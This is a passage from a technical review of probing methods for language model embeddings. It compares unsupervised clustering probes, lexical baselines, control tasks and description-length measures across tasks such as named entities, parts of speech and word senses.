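|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.85 | 1.45 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Batch only | 4.78 | 31.23 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
| Instance only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Both | 7.00 | 1.10 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

With only the batch penalty, the probe divides each phrase almost evenly among the 32 classes, while with only the instance penalty it puts everything into one cluster. With both, it forms the equivalent of seven clear clusters, but yes/no accuracy drops by eight points. For comparison, a probe trained directly on the gold labels had an F1 of 0.87.

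The gold labels had some influence on the clusters, because Michael and colleagues chose the penalty weights that gave the best F1 against those labels in trials on entities and dependencies. For the main experiments, they trained five probes on each task and kept the one whose clusters agreed best with those of the other four.

### The categories that emerged

ELMo and BERT-large both reached an F1 of 0.50 on named entities, but they separated different types. The table gives F1 for individual gold labels.

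| Gold label | BERT-large | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Percentage | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Organisation | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Event | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Law | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Language | 0.01 | 0.01 |

ELMo's clusters include a clear class of people. BERT's clusters separate dates but mix people with places and nationalities. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT's tokeniser may be partly responsible for this mixing, because it splits rare words such as names into pieces. Neither model produced a class for events, laws or languages, categories that may require more knowledge of the world.

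Some clusters did not match the annotated categories. The gold labels separate cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinal numbers ("third"), but both models separated small numbers from large ones at about seven and grouped the small cardinals with the ordinals.

The syntactic clusters were broader than the gold labels. Among dependencies, BERT-large's clusters grouped the arguments of verbs, such as subjects and objects. They also grouped modifiers that usually come before the word they depend on, such as determiners and adjectives, and modifiers that usually follow it, such as relative clauses. Punctuation formed its own group. Among constituents, complete clauses went together, as did phrases that begin with a question word.

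For semantic roles, the clusters were much finer than the gold labels, with a diversity of about 20 compared with 8.73. The gold labels come from PropBank, an annotation scheme that numbers the main participants in an event. Arg0 is typically the one who acts, and Arg1 the one acted upon. In BERT-large's clusters, Arg0 had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.17, and Arg1 had 0.50 and 0.09. Low recall with fairly high precision means that the probe split each role among several clusters without mixing it too much with others. Michael and colleagues find this plausible because the meaning of a numbered role in PropBank depends on the verb.

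However, the penalties favor splitting whether or not the resulting clusters are meaningful. On coreference, where "yes" covers a single gold category, the BERT-large probe formed the equivalent of 15.6 clusters. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find fine structure even in a binary task. It could equally mean that we can learn little from the number of clusters until someone examines their contents, and for the core roles Michael and colleagues report only precision and recall.

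They describe their test as having high specificity but low power. A category that the probe finds is probably prominent in the vectors, because the probe had no labels to learn it from, but a category it doesn't find may still be there. They had the contextual models in mind, but the same caution applies to the lexical baseline.

### The lexical baseline's clusters

The lexical baseline was the same probe applied to BERT-large's embedding layer. In each table cell, the first number is for the lexical baseline and the second is for the full model.

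| Task | Yes/no accuracy | Diversity | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.74 → 0.86 | 4.33 → 7.50 | 0.19 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.53 | 0.26 → 0.50 |
| Dependencies | 0.50 → 0.77 | 1.33 → 11.22 | 0.06 → 0.14 | 0.86 → 0.33 | 0.11 → 0.19 |
| Constituents | 0.50 → 0.61 | 1.47 → 7.80 | 0.22 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.34 | 0.34 → 0.35 |
| Semantic roles | 0.46 → 0.88 | 2.81 → 18.70 | 0.19 → 0.37 | 0.39 → 0.17 | 0.26 → 0.24 |
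| Coreference | 0.78 → 0.87 | 1.60 → 15.57 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.78 → 0.09 | 0.87 → 0.17 |

Michael and colleagues found that the lexical baseline's normalised PMI was close to zero on every task. They wrote that the baseline encodes virtually no information about gold categories, and left it out of the rest of their analysis. They based their conclusion about richer categories on all the measures together, since F1 alone would not support it for constituents or semantic roles.

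#### Failure on the yes/no task

The accuracies in the first column of the table make most of this comparison doubtful. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.50, and the lexical probe scored 0.50 on dependencies, 0.50 on constituents and 0.46 on semantic roles. The method uses the yes/no task to direct the probe towards relevant features, such as those that distinguish linked words from unlinked ones, so a probe that has not learned the task has little basis for forming clusters.

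The near-zero PMI on dependencies adds little to this, because it reflects the same collapse as the low diversity. A diversity of 1.33 means that nearly all the pairs went into one cluster, and in a single cluster every pair of labels has a PMI of zero.

The words themselves are also unlikely to be so uninformative. "The" often depends on "dog" and almost never on "of", so a probe given only the two words should do better than guessing when the alternatives are random pairs. The probe could also have divided the inputs in many ways, because different words have different vectors, and any even split would have reduced the batch penalty. Training probably settled on a poor solution. Michael and colleagues had tuned the penalty weights on BERT-large's contextual embeddings, where the yes/no task was easy to learn. The penalties can outweigh the yes/no loss several times over, so the same weights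 may have overwhelmed a weaker signal. They did not tune separate weights for the lexical probe, so nobody knows how much structure it would have found with suitable ones.

Two results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. On constituents, the contextual probe also did poorly on the yes/no task, scoring 0.61, but it still formed the equivalent of 7.8 clusters, with a precision of 0.35. In another task, the probe decides whether two phrases are related in some way, such as a company and its founder. The lexical probe and multilingual BERT both scored 0.76 on this task, but multilingual BERT's clusters had about twice the precision (0.15 against 0.07) and twice the F1 (0.26 against 0.13). Contextual embeddings seem easier for the method to divide into useful clusters, even when they give no advantage on the yes/no task.

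#### Entities as the fairer test

On entities, the lexical probe did learn the task, with an accuracy of 0.74 compared with 0.86 for BERT-large. But its F1 was 0.26, about half of BERT-large's 0.50 and barely above the 0.23 obtained by putting everything in one cluster.

The number of clusters cannot account for this difference. ELMo's diversity, or effective number of clusters, was not much higher than the lexical baseline's (5.07 against 4.33), but its precision was 0.40 against 0.19 and its recall 0.66 against 0.39. Multilingual BERT had fewer effective clusters than the baseline (3.29) but higher precision (0.25). Fewer clusters normally mean lower precision, because merging clusters can mix labels but cannot separate them. This is the study's best evidence that entity types are more prominent in contextual embeddings.

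Even so, the lexical baseline's clusters follow entity types to a small extent. Their precision was 0.19. If the probe had assigned entities to clusters at random, precision would have been about 0.13, the same as for a single cluster.

ELMo's class of people, the most striking category in the study, has no baseline from ELMo itself. The only lexical baseline comes from BERT-large. ELMo's layer 0 might separate personal names better because it reflects spelling. The F1 of 0.81 shows that the class is prominent in ELMo's vectors, but without a run on layer 0, it doesn't show that the class comes from context.

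#### Why F1 favours the lexical baseline on roles

On semantic roles the lexical baseline has a higher F1 than BERT-large (0.26 against 0.24), for the same reason as in the ten-phrase example. Its few large clusters keep phrases with the same role together, which gives a recall of 0.39, but they also mix roles, which lowers precision to 0.19. BERT-large's many small clusters have almost twice the precision and less than half the recall. F1 penalizes mixing roles as heavily as splitting them across clusters, although only mixing loses information about the gold labels.

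Coreference is the extreme case because it has only one gold category, so every clustering has perfect precision and F1 depends entirely on how little the probe splits that category. The lexical baseline scores 0.87 against 0.17 because it keeps most examples together, so its higher score is not evidence about its vectors. The scores on constituents are close, 0.34 against 0.35, for the same reason, since the lexical baseline there had an effective 1.47 clusters and a recall of 0.80.

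#### Information that the method did not bring out

Supervised probes on the same embedding layer had already shown that word identity predicts entity types well, with an F1 of 91.8 out of 100. The two F1 scores measure different things, but the gap between them is still large enough to matter. The non-contextual embeddings contained most of the information needed to tell people from dates, but latent subclass learning did not recover it.

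Several of the categories that emerged from the contextual embeddings can be recognised from the words alone. For example, "three" is a small number in any sentence, and percentages usually contain "percent" or a percent sign. Among the semantic roles, BERT-large's clusters partly separated modal verbs and negation, with F1 scores of 0.49 and 0.45, and Michael and colleagues note that lexical cues, along with position, identify both. The lexical probe formed no such clusters, and a lack of information cannot explain why.

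The two kinds of probe probably differ because they need the information in different forms. Suppose that many weak features of a word's vector each slightly indicate whether the word names a person. A supervised probe can learn to add them up from 128,000 labelled examples. A probe without fine-grained labels is more likely to divide the vectors along a few strong features, which may have nothing to do with entity types. If this is right, the contextual layers help with entities mainly by arranging more clearly the information that the word already supplies. Rearranging word vectors can't be enough for dependencies and semantic roles, because the same noun can be the subject of one sentence and the object of the next.

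Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-free Probing of Syntax*, found the same difference between layers. A supervised probe could recover parts of speech and phrase labels about equally well from all of BERT's layers, but their clustering method worked best on the middle layers. A layer from which a probe can recover categories using labels may therefore not separate them clearly enough for a method without labels to find them. When they trained their method on the clustering loss alone, it easily put every word in one cluster, a collapse that Michael and colleagues had also guarded against. They prevented this by also training the method to reconstruct the original vectors.

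### Clustering with and without a sentence

Deeper layers may arrange information more clearly without drawing on the surrounding sentence. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) clustered 1,049 words and short phrases that psychologists had sorted into 34 categories in the 1970s, such as "robin" under birds and "chair" under furniture. It compared the embedding layer with the deeper layers in more than 40 models of up to 72 billion parameters. The k-means algorithm received only the vectors and the number of categories.

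They scored the clusters with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human categories and 0 for chance agreement, so putting everything in one cluster scores 0. The embedding layers averaged about 0.45, and the best deeper layer of each model averaged about 0.55.

The contextual embeddings came from putting every item into the same sentence, such as "This is a robin" or "This is a chair". The sentence shows that the word is a noun, which helps with a word like "saw", but not that a robin is a bird. Most of the gain must therefore come from what the deeper layers do with the word itself. Part of this is combining the word's pieces, since the tokenisers split the items into about two pieces on average. A gap between the embedding layer and the deeper layers can thus arise with almost no help from context, which could also explain some of the gap on entities in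 the 2020 study.

The size of the gain is uncertain. Shani and colleagues chose the deeper layer that agreed best with the human categories, which favours the contextual side because there are several deeper layers to choose from and only one embedding layer. An appendix lists much lower scores for the embedding layers than the main text does, with BERT-large between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three datasets. If the appendix scores are right, the gain is larger than 0.10, but that doesn't make the sentence any more informative.

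GloVe and word2vec, a similar set of vectors, came close to the best layers of modern models, so clear categories can form in vectors that don't depend on the sentence a word appears in. A lack of such categories in non-contextual embeddings is therefore a less likely explanation for why the lexical probe of 2020 found nothing, although BERT's embedding layer may be less well organised than GloVe.

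*Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) found that, in models trained on program code, many lower-layer clusters group tokens that share a prefix, suffix or other string of letters. These patterns persisted in the deeper layers, where they increasingly appeared in clusters whose tokens also had a consistent role in the program's structure. A cluster from a deep layer may therefore reflect both spelling and context.

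#### Parts of speech

For parts of speech, the comparison is instead with methods that give each word type a single tag. Gupta and colleagues used vectors from multilingual BERT to cluster the words of the Wall Street Journal collection into 45 groups. They then labelled each cluster with its most frequent gold tag and counted the tokens labelled correctly.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| K-means on contextual embeddings | 72.4 |
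| Deep clustering of contextual embeddings | 77.6 |
| The same, with added information about word endings | 79.5 |
| Older method, one tag for each word type | 80.2 |

The older method, from 2012, cannot separate the two uses of "blind", yet it did slightly better than any of the contextual clusterings. It is not a strict lexical baseline, because its designers wrote rules for features such as hyphens and apostrophes, and Gupta and colleagues do not consider it directly comparable to the contextual clusterings. But its score shows that clusters can match gold parts of speech at about 80% without separating a word's different uses. To show that such a match comes from context, researchers would have to look at the words that change their part of speech.

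#### Word senses

Word senses are a harder test for a lexical baseline, because a single vector for "bank" can't distinguish its river sense from its money sense. In word sense induction, a system tries to cluster the occurrences of one word by sense. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, tested such systems on nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor, a collection of English text with a dictionary sense marked for each word. They kept the natural mix of words with one sense and words with several, whereas earlier test sets had favoured words with several senses.

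Mosolova and colleagues' simplest baseline puts all the occurrences of a word into one cluster. Clustering non-contextual embeddings would give the same result, since every occurrence of a word has the same vector, so this serves as a lexical baseline that needs no training. On the development data it had a B-cubed F1 of 73.6 out of 100, while clusters of BERT-large's contextual embeddings reached 71.1. The best earlier system, PolyLM, which learns separate vectors for the senses of a word, reached 73.0. When the clustering algorithm was given 150 extra unlabelled sentences for each word, BERT-large matched the baseline at 73.6, but on the test data it reached 74.0 against the baseline's 74.4.

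BERT's vectors may still contain information about senses. Many words in ordinary text have only one sense, so splitting their uses into several clusters is always an error. F1 also favors keeping uses together, as it does with semantic roles. On SemEval 2010, an older test set with more ambiguous words, the one-cluster baseline had an F1 of 64.1, compared with 52.8 for the best system, although the baseline's clusters had zero mutual information with the gold senses.

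Normalised mutual information favours clusters that are too small, whereas F1 favours clusters that are too large. On the same test set, a baseline that put every occurrence into its own cluster scored 19.5 on normalised mutual information, and no real system exceeded 8.1. A comparison between contextual and non-contextual clusters can therefore depend on which measure researchers report. On SemCor, PolyLM scored below the single-cluster baseline on F1 but above it on normalised mutual information, with 33.6 against 28.1.

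Mosolova and colleagues also reported scores for each part of speech. On nouns and adjectives, the single cluster scored highest. On verbs, which have the most senses, BERT-large scored slightly higher, at 65.8 against 65.7. Its score rose to 67.8 after they trained it to give similar vectors to example sentences that Wiktionary lists under the same sense.

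## Random labels for each word type as a second control

A lexical baseline tests whether context helps by giving the probe different vectors for the same task. However, a probe can also score well by memorising its training labels. It could learn from the labelled sentences that "table" is a noun, even if the language model had never grouped "table" with other nouns. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how easily this happens by keeping the vectors and changing the labels. Its control task gives each word type a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising which one goes with each word.

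### Building a control task

Hewitt and Liang built their part-of-speech control from Wall Street Journal text with 45 tags. For each word type, they drew one tag at random according to the tag frequencies in the real text. They then replaced the gold label of every token with the tag drawn for its type, in both the training and the test sentences, and trained a new probe of the same design on the same ELMo vectors.

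With invented draws, the two example sentences about love would look like this:

| Word | Real tag in "love is blind" | Real tag in "greed can blind love" | Control label in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| love | noun | noun | preposition |
| blind | adjective | verb | plural noun |

The real tag of "blind" changes with the sentence, while its control label never does. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

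selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

No probe can get every random label right, because a word that first appears in the test text has a label that nothing in training reveals. Pimentel and colleagues worked out the best possible strategy, which is to repeat the stored label for known words and guess the commonest label for new ones:

best control accuracy = 1 − (share of new words × share of labels other than the commonest)

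If 3% of the test tokens were new words and the most common label covered 13% of tokens, the ceiling would be 1 − 0.03 × 0.87, or about 97.4%.

Hewitt and Liang also built a control for dependencies. In the real task, the probe predicts which word each word depends on. Sentences differ in length, so a random label can't be a fixed position such as "the ninth word". Hewitt and Liang instead randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: it always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

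### How much probes can memorise

All the scores below come from ELMo's first contextual layer.

| Part-of-speech probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe improves accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control. The larger probe has far more room to store individual words, with over a million weights compared with about 46,000 in the linear one. Even the linear probe memorises enough words to reach 71.2% on the control, partly because a small number of frequent words make up much of any text.

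Researchers had usually tried to limit large probes with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Hewitt and Liang found that it didn't help here. With 40% dropout, the control accuracy of the probe with one hidden layer rose from 92.8 to 93.4. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

For dependencies, the simplest probe scored 89.0 on the real task and 82.4 on the control. The probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3 and 93.0, so its selectivity was −0.7. Following one of three fixed rules, as the control requires, is easier than finding the word on which another word depends, so a probe may do better on the control however much syntax the vectors contain. The negative selectivity therefore doesn't mean that ELMo's vectors lack syntax. It also means that selectivity isn't the part of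 a score that remains after subtracting what the probe memorised.

The same thing happens in newer models. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, probed two Pythia models, of about 410 million and one billion parameters, at 19 points in their training. Selectivity stayed negative for the length of a word's dependency link and for its depth below the root. A word's identity fully determines its random label but is a much weaker guide to its depth in a particular sentence.

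### ELMo's first layer against its second

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers with an untrained encoder, which kept ELMo's trained character-based embeddings but processed them with a network (a BiLSTM) whose weights were random. These are the linear probe's scores:

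| Vectors | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

With a linear probe, the second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than a network that has learned nothing about context. With a hidden layer in the probe, it is slightly less accurate (97.0 against 97.1). But its selectivity is higher with both probes, by 10.8 points with the linear one and 7.2 points with the one that has a hidden layer.

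Hewitt and Liang attribute this to how easily a probe can recognise the word. The random labels depend only on the word, so control accuracy measures this ease. It falls from 75.7 on the untrained encoder to 71.2 on ELMo's first layer and 65.2 on its second. Word identity is also a strong clue to the real tag. A probe on the second layer has less access to this clue but tags almost as well, so it probably relies more on part-of-speech information that ELMo has learned to represent. On the first layer, and even more on the untrained encoder, the probe can do well by recognising the word and recalling its usual tag.

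The second layer is more selective only because its control score is lower, since it also does slightly worse on the real task. The scores show that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, but not that the probe relied on it for the real tags. Scores on ambiguous words alone would test this more directly. Hewitt and Liang's simplest dependency probe is an exception to their claim that the second layer is more selective for every probe. Its selectivity was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second, and its accuracy fell from 89.7 to 84.5.

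### Fewer labelled examples

Reducing the training data is another way to show whether a probe is memorising words. A probe has to learn each memorised word separately, but it can learn a general pattern from a few examples and apply it to new words. Zhang and Bowman used this method in 2018 to explain why their untrained encoders tagged so well. The table shows the percentage of tokens tagged correctly, using the best contextual layer of each encoder.

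| Labelled sentences used | Lookup table | Untrained encoder | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

The trained model's lead over the untrained encoder grows from 3.2 points to 5.5 and then to 20.3. With 1% of the labels, about 400 sentences, the untrained encoder's contextual layers do worse than its random embeddings, which score up to 79.5. Mixing each word randomly with its neighbours makes it harder to recognise, and the probe needs many examples to overcome this.

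The amount of labeled data can reverse a ranking. Zhang and Bowman also trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input sentence. With all the labels, the untrained encoder beat every contextual layer of the autoencoders, none of which scored above 93.1. With 1% of the labels, the best of these layers scored 82.3, compared with 74.5 for the untrained encoder.

Hewitt and Liang found that smaller training sets also made part-of-speech probes more selective. For dependency probes, however, smaller sets markedly lowered accuracy on the real task, so reducing the training data works best for properties that a probe can learn from few examples.

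### Measuring effort in bits

Small probes and small training sets both limit the effort that a probe can put into a task, but a researcher has to choose the limit. Voita and Titov proposed measuring the effort directly, as a description length. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe, the cost is:

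cost of the labels = −Σ log₂ P(label | vector)

A label takes 0.15 bits to encode if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 6.6 bits if the probe gives it 0.01. Without a probe, each of 45 equally likely tags would take about 5.5 bits.

Bob can't have the trained probe in advance, because training it requires the labels. Voita and Titov account for this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice also sends the probe's weights:

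total cost = KL(β ‖ α) + expected cost of the labels

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on α, a probability distribution over the weights, and β is the distribution after training. The KL divergence measures how far β has moved from α, so the total is high if the probe needs many precisely set weights. The online code trains the probe on growing portions of the data. Alice doesn't have to send the weights, because Bob can train the same probe on the labels he has already received. She uses the probe to encode all but the first 0.1% of the labels.

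The two codes gave similar results. The table shows the variational code's length, in thousands of bits, for a probe with two hidden layers on ELMo.

| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random labels | Code length, real tags | Code length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First contextual | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second contextual | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

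On the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on random labels than on real tags. This is to be expected, although Voita and Titov treat it as a failure of accuracy as a measure. The word completely determines its random label, while the real tag of a word such as "blind" depends on the sentence, which the embedding layer doesn't include. Measured by code length, the random labels take more effort to learn. The variational method, which removes units that the probe doesn't need, left 33 and 49 units in the probe's hidden layers for the real tags, against 214 and 137 for the random labels. ELMo's non-contextual embeddings are therefore already organised partly by part of speech, so the lexical baseline's success can't all be due to the probe memorising one word at a time.

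The code for the real tags shrinks from 163 at the embedding layer to 85 at the first contextual layer, which Voita and Titov call a drastic difference. Much of the apparent contrast with the 3.8-point gain in accuracy comes from comparing a ratio with a difference in points. In relative terms, the code shrinks by 48% and the number of errors falls by 60%.

On the edge probing tasks, the embedding layer's code was also about twice as long as the first contextual layer's for parts of speech, constituents, dependencies and semantic roles. It was about 1.5 times as long for entities, 1.4 times for relations and 1.1 times for coreference.

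Code length doesn't show which of ELMo's layers represents part of speech better. The codes for random labels get longer from layer to layer, which supports Hewitt and Liang's view that word identity becomes harder to read. The code for the real tags is shorter on the first layer than on the second (85 against 103), but selectivity is higher on the second. Easily readable word identity could also shorten the first layer's code, so ranking layers by code length may have the same problem as ranking them by accuracy.

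Code length is at least more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov changed the random starting weights, the two contextual layers swapped ranks in accuracy (97.48 against 97.31 in one run, 97.38 against 97.48 in another), but the layers' code lengths remained clearly different. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) still prefers the online code to accuracy because a probe may also reach high accuracy on random labels or on an untrained network.

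### Whether memorising is a fault

Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need a baseline but objected to using control tasks. A control task removes ambiguity by giving each word type a single label, so "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, and the best possible probe is a lookup table. They doubted that researchers could learn much about probing for linguistic structure from a task so unlike natural language.

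The control task deliberately leaves out ambiguity, however, because it measures how well a probe could do by storing one label per word. It doesn't need to resemble a language for that. The objection applies more strongly to subtracting the control score from the real task's score, because only the real task contains ambiguous words, so the two scores have different ceilings.

Their second objection is that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is part of knowing a language. An English speaker has to memorise the word "table" and can't deduce it from a rule. Researchers who choose the most selective probe are therefore choosing one that is bad at memorising, which competent speakers do well.

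One reply is that it matters where the memorising happens. If a language model has learned from raw text that "table" behaves like other nouns, that is knowledge in the model. If the probe has learned it from 40,000 sentences tagged by human annotators, the knowledge comes from the annotators. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended this distinction by splitting the probe's average loss into three parts:

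loss = uncertainty of the labels − information in the vectors + the probe's shortfall

The shortfall is the distance between the probe's predictions and the best possible predictions from the same vectors. A low loss can come from informative vectors or from a small shortfall. Zhu and Rudzicz interpret a small shortfall as the probe learning the task.

This doesn't fully answer Pimentel and colleagues, who want the shortfall to be as small as possible. On their view, probing estimates how much information the vectors contain, and the best probe gives the best estimate. Hewitt and Liang pointed out that their larger probe tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because the model kept signs that a word is plural separate from signs that it is a name, and the probe combined them. Pimentel and colleagues replied that the larger probe was still more accurate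 overall, so a simpler probe would misrepresent the vectors more often.

The disagreement is about what a probe should measure. Memorising labels word by word does no harm if the aim is to measure how much anyone could work out from a vector, but it makes it hard to see how the model has organised its vocabulary. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that researchers may care about how easy information is to extract, but said that nobody had properly defined ease of extraction. Voita and Titov's code length is one attempt to define it.

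### Whether the control measures only the probe

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe itself can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on the smallest version of GPT-2. They used two ordinary probes and a method with no separate classifier, which puts trainable vectors before the text and has GPT-2 itself predict the label as the next token. They then replaced all of GPT-2's weights with random ones and repeated the control task.

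| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random labels, trained GPT-2 | Random labels, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell between the last two columns for all three methods, so it doesn't measure only the probe. Selectivity also gave a misleading ranking. Prompting was the least selective method on the trained model, at 19.8 against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random model it learned almost nothing about real tags, scoring 13.1, only slightly above the 12.6 from always guessing the most common tag.

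Randomising GPT-2's weights weakens the prompting probe as well as the vectors, because that probe relies partly on GPT-2 to make its predictions. The ordinary probes don't rely on GPT-2 in this way, but their control scores still fell by 13 and 24 points.

The result refutes the claim that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers already relied on that claim being false, since they used one kind of probe and explained its different control scores by how easily it could read word identity from each set of vectors. Randomising a model's weights can also raise or lower control accuracy. The linear probe's score rose from 71.2 to 75.7 on ELMo and fell from 48.8 to 35.8 on GPT-2, perhaps because the untrained ELMo kept its trained embeddings. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the vectors. It can help a researcher choose between ordinary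 probes on the same vectors, but a difference in selectivity between two sets of vectors could come from performance on the real task or from how easily the probe recognises words.

The dependence also weakens Zhu and Rudzicz's argument that control tasks are equivalent to the control that Pimentel and colleagues proposed instead, which simplifies the vectors. Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation treats the random labels as independent of the vectors, but any vector that identifies its word also determines the word's random label. Their experiments give the claim little support. Over more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the criteria based on the two controls was only 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. These correlations are weak. Zhu and Rudzicz consider the agreement high because the correlations between the accuracy-based and loss-based versions of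 a single criterion were comparable, from 0.06 to 0.18, but those are weak too.

### High selectivity without context

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Even if this is right, the encoding may have nothing to do with context. Suppose a model's embedding layer places nouns in one cluster and verbs in another. A linear probe can then separate nouns from verbs with a few weights, but it can't do the same for random labels, which don't follow the clusters. The probe's selectivity will be high even though the embeddings contain no information about the sentence in which a word appears.

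*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a similar result when it measured selectivity at several depths of newer models. For German words in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe's selectivity for inflection, the grammatical form of a word, rose from 0.29 at the lowest depth to 0.60 at the top. Selectivity for the lexeme, the dictionary word to which a form belongs, never exceeded 0.10. Predicting the lexeme means recognising the word, so a probe that does it well will also do well on the control. The low selectivity therefore doesn't mean that the model fails to represent words.

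Control tasks and lexical baselines measure different things. High selectivity suggests that the vectors group words in a way that fits the labels, while a higher score than the embedding layer's shows that the sentence adds information beyond the word itself. A study that reports only selectivity therefore can't attribute a property to context.

### Control tasks for African languages

Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a part-of-speech control for MasakhaPOS, a collection of tagged text in African languages. They probed seven models in six languages, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. The table gives the selectivity of the best layer in four of the models, in percentage points.

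| Model | Swahili | Igbo | Hausa | Luganda | isiXhosa | Naija Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R-large | 19.1 | 3.3 | 14.5 | 20.0 | 38.2 | 19.6 |
| AfroXLMR-large | 21.8 | 7.6 | 16.6 | 27.0 | 42.5 | 22.0 |
| AfriBERTa | 18.8 | −0.8 | 14.8 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 14.6 |
| AfroLM | 23.6 | 3.4 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 38.9 | 27.3 |

XLM-R was trained on text in 100 languages, only eight of them African, and AfroXLMR is the same model after further training on 17 African languages. The further training raised the large model's selectivity in all six languages, including Luganda, which was not among the 17. Aduah and Meyer conclude that this kind of training improves the model's internal representations. The smaller model's results support this less consistently, since its selectivity for Igbo fell from 6.0 to 4.2.

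Comparing languages is riskier. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low scores for Igbo to the scarcity of its language family, Volta-Niger, in the training data. But AfriBERTa and AfroLM were trained on Igbo text and still scored lower on Igbo than the smaller XLM-R, whose African training data included no Volta-Niger languages. AfriBERTa had no isiXhosa in its training data, yet it was more selective on isiXhosa than any of the seven models was on any other language.

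The control task may explain part of this. isiXhosa builds long words from many prefixes and suffixes, so more of its test words are probably missing from the training text. A probe can't have learned the random labels of those words, which lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity, regardless of what the model encodes about the language. Where words repeat more often, memorising is easier and selectivity falls. Differences between models within one language are safer to interpret, because every model is tested on the same words and random labels.

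Aduah and Meyer didn't use control tasks for named entities or for the topics of news articles. For both, they compared the models with untrained networks instead. They had no control task for named entities because a name can run over several words, and it isn't obvious how to give such a span a random label by word type. Belinkov had raised the same difficulty for properties of whole sentences.

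Other studies have adapted this control to their data or avoided the need for it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a probe predicts how many times a given letter occurs in a word, and no word appears in both the training and the test data. Memorising a label for each training word therefore wouldn't help the probe at test time, so the study needs no control task. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting a vector from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control therefore assigns a random label to each position instead of each word type. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it.

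## How much the sentence adds to the word in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues objected to control tasks, which change the labels, and proposed keeping the labels and simplifying the vectors instead, as a lexical baseline does. They measured, in bits, how much more information about the labels multilingual BERT's contextual embeddings gave than non-contextual ones in eleven languages. For English parts of speech, the contextual embeddings gave slightly more. For Finnish, they gave either a good deal more or slightly less, depending on which non-contextual embeddings served as the baseline. Pimentel and colleagues also argued that a perfect version of this measurement would show only how ambiguous a language's words are, not anything about the model.

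### Information in bits

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the evidence:

H(*T*) = −Σ *p*(*t*) log₂ *p*(*t*)

Here *T* is the label, and *p*(*t*) is the share of tokens labelled *t*. The English text in the study has 16 part-of-speech tags. Their entropy would be 4 bits if they were equally common, but it is 3.61 bits.

The conditional entropy H(*T* | *R*) is the average uncertainty about the label *T* that remains after seeing the vector *R*. The mutual information between the label and the vector is H(*T*) minus H(*T* | *R*).

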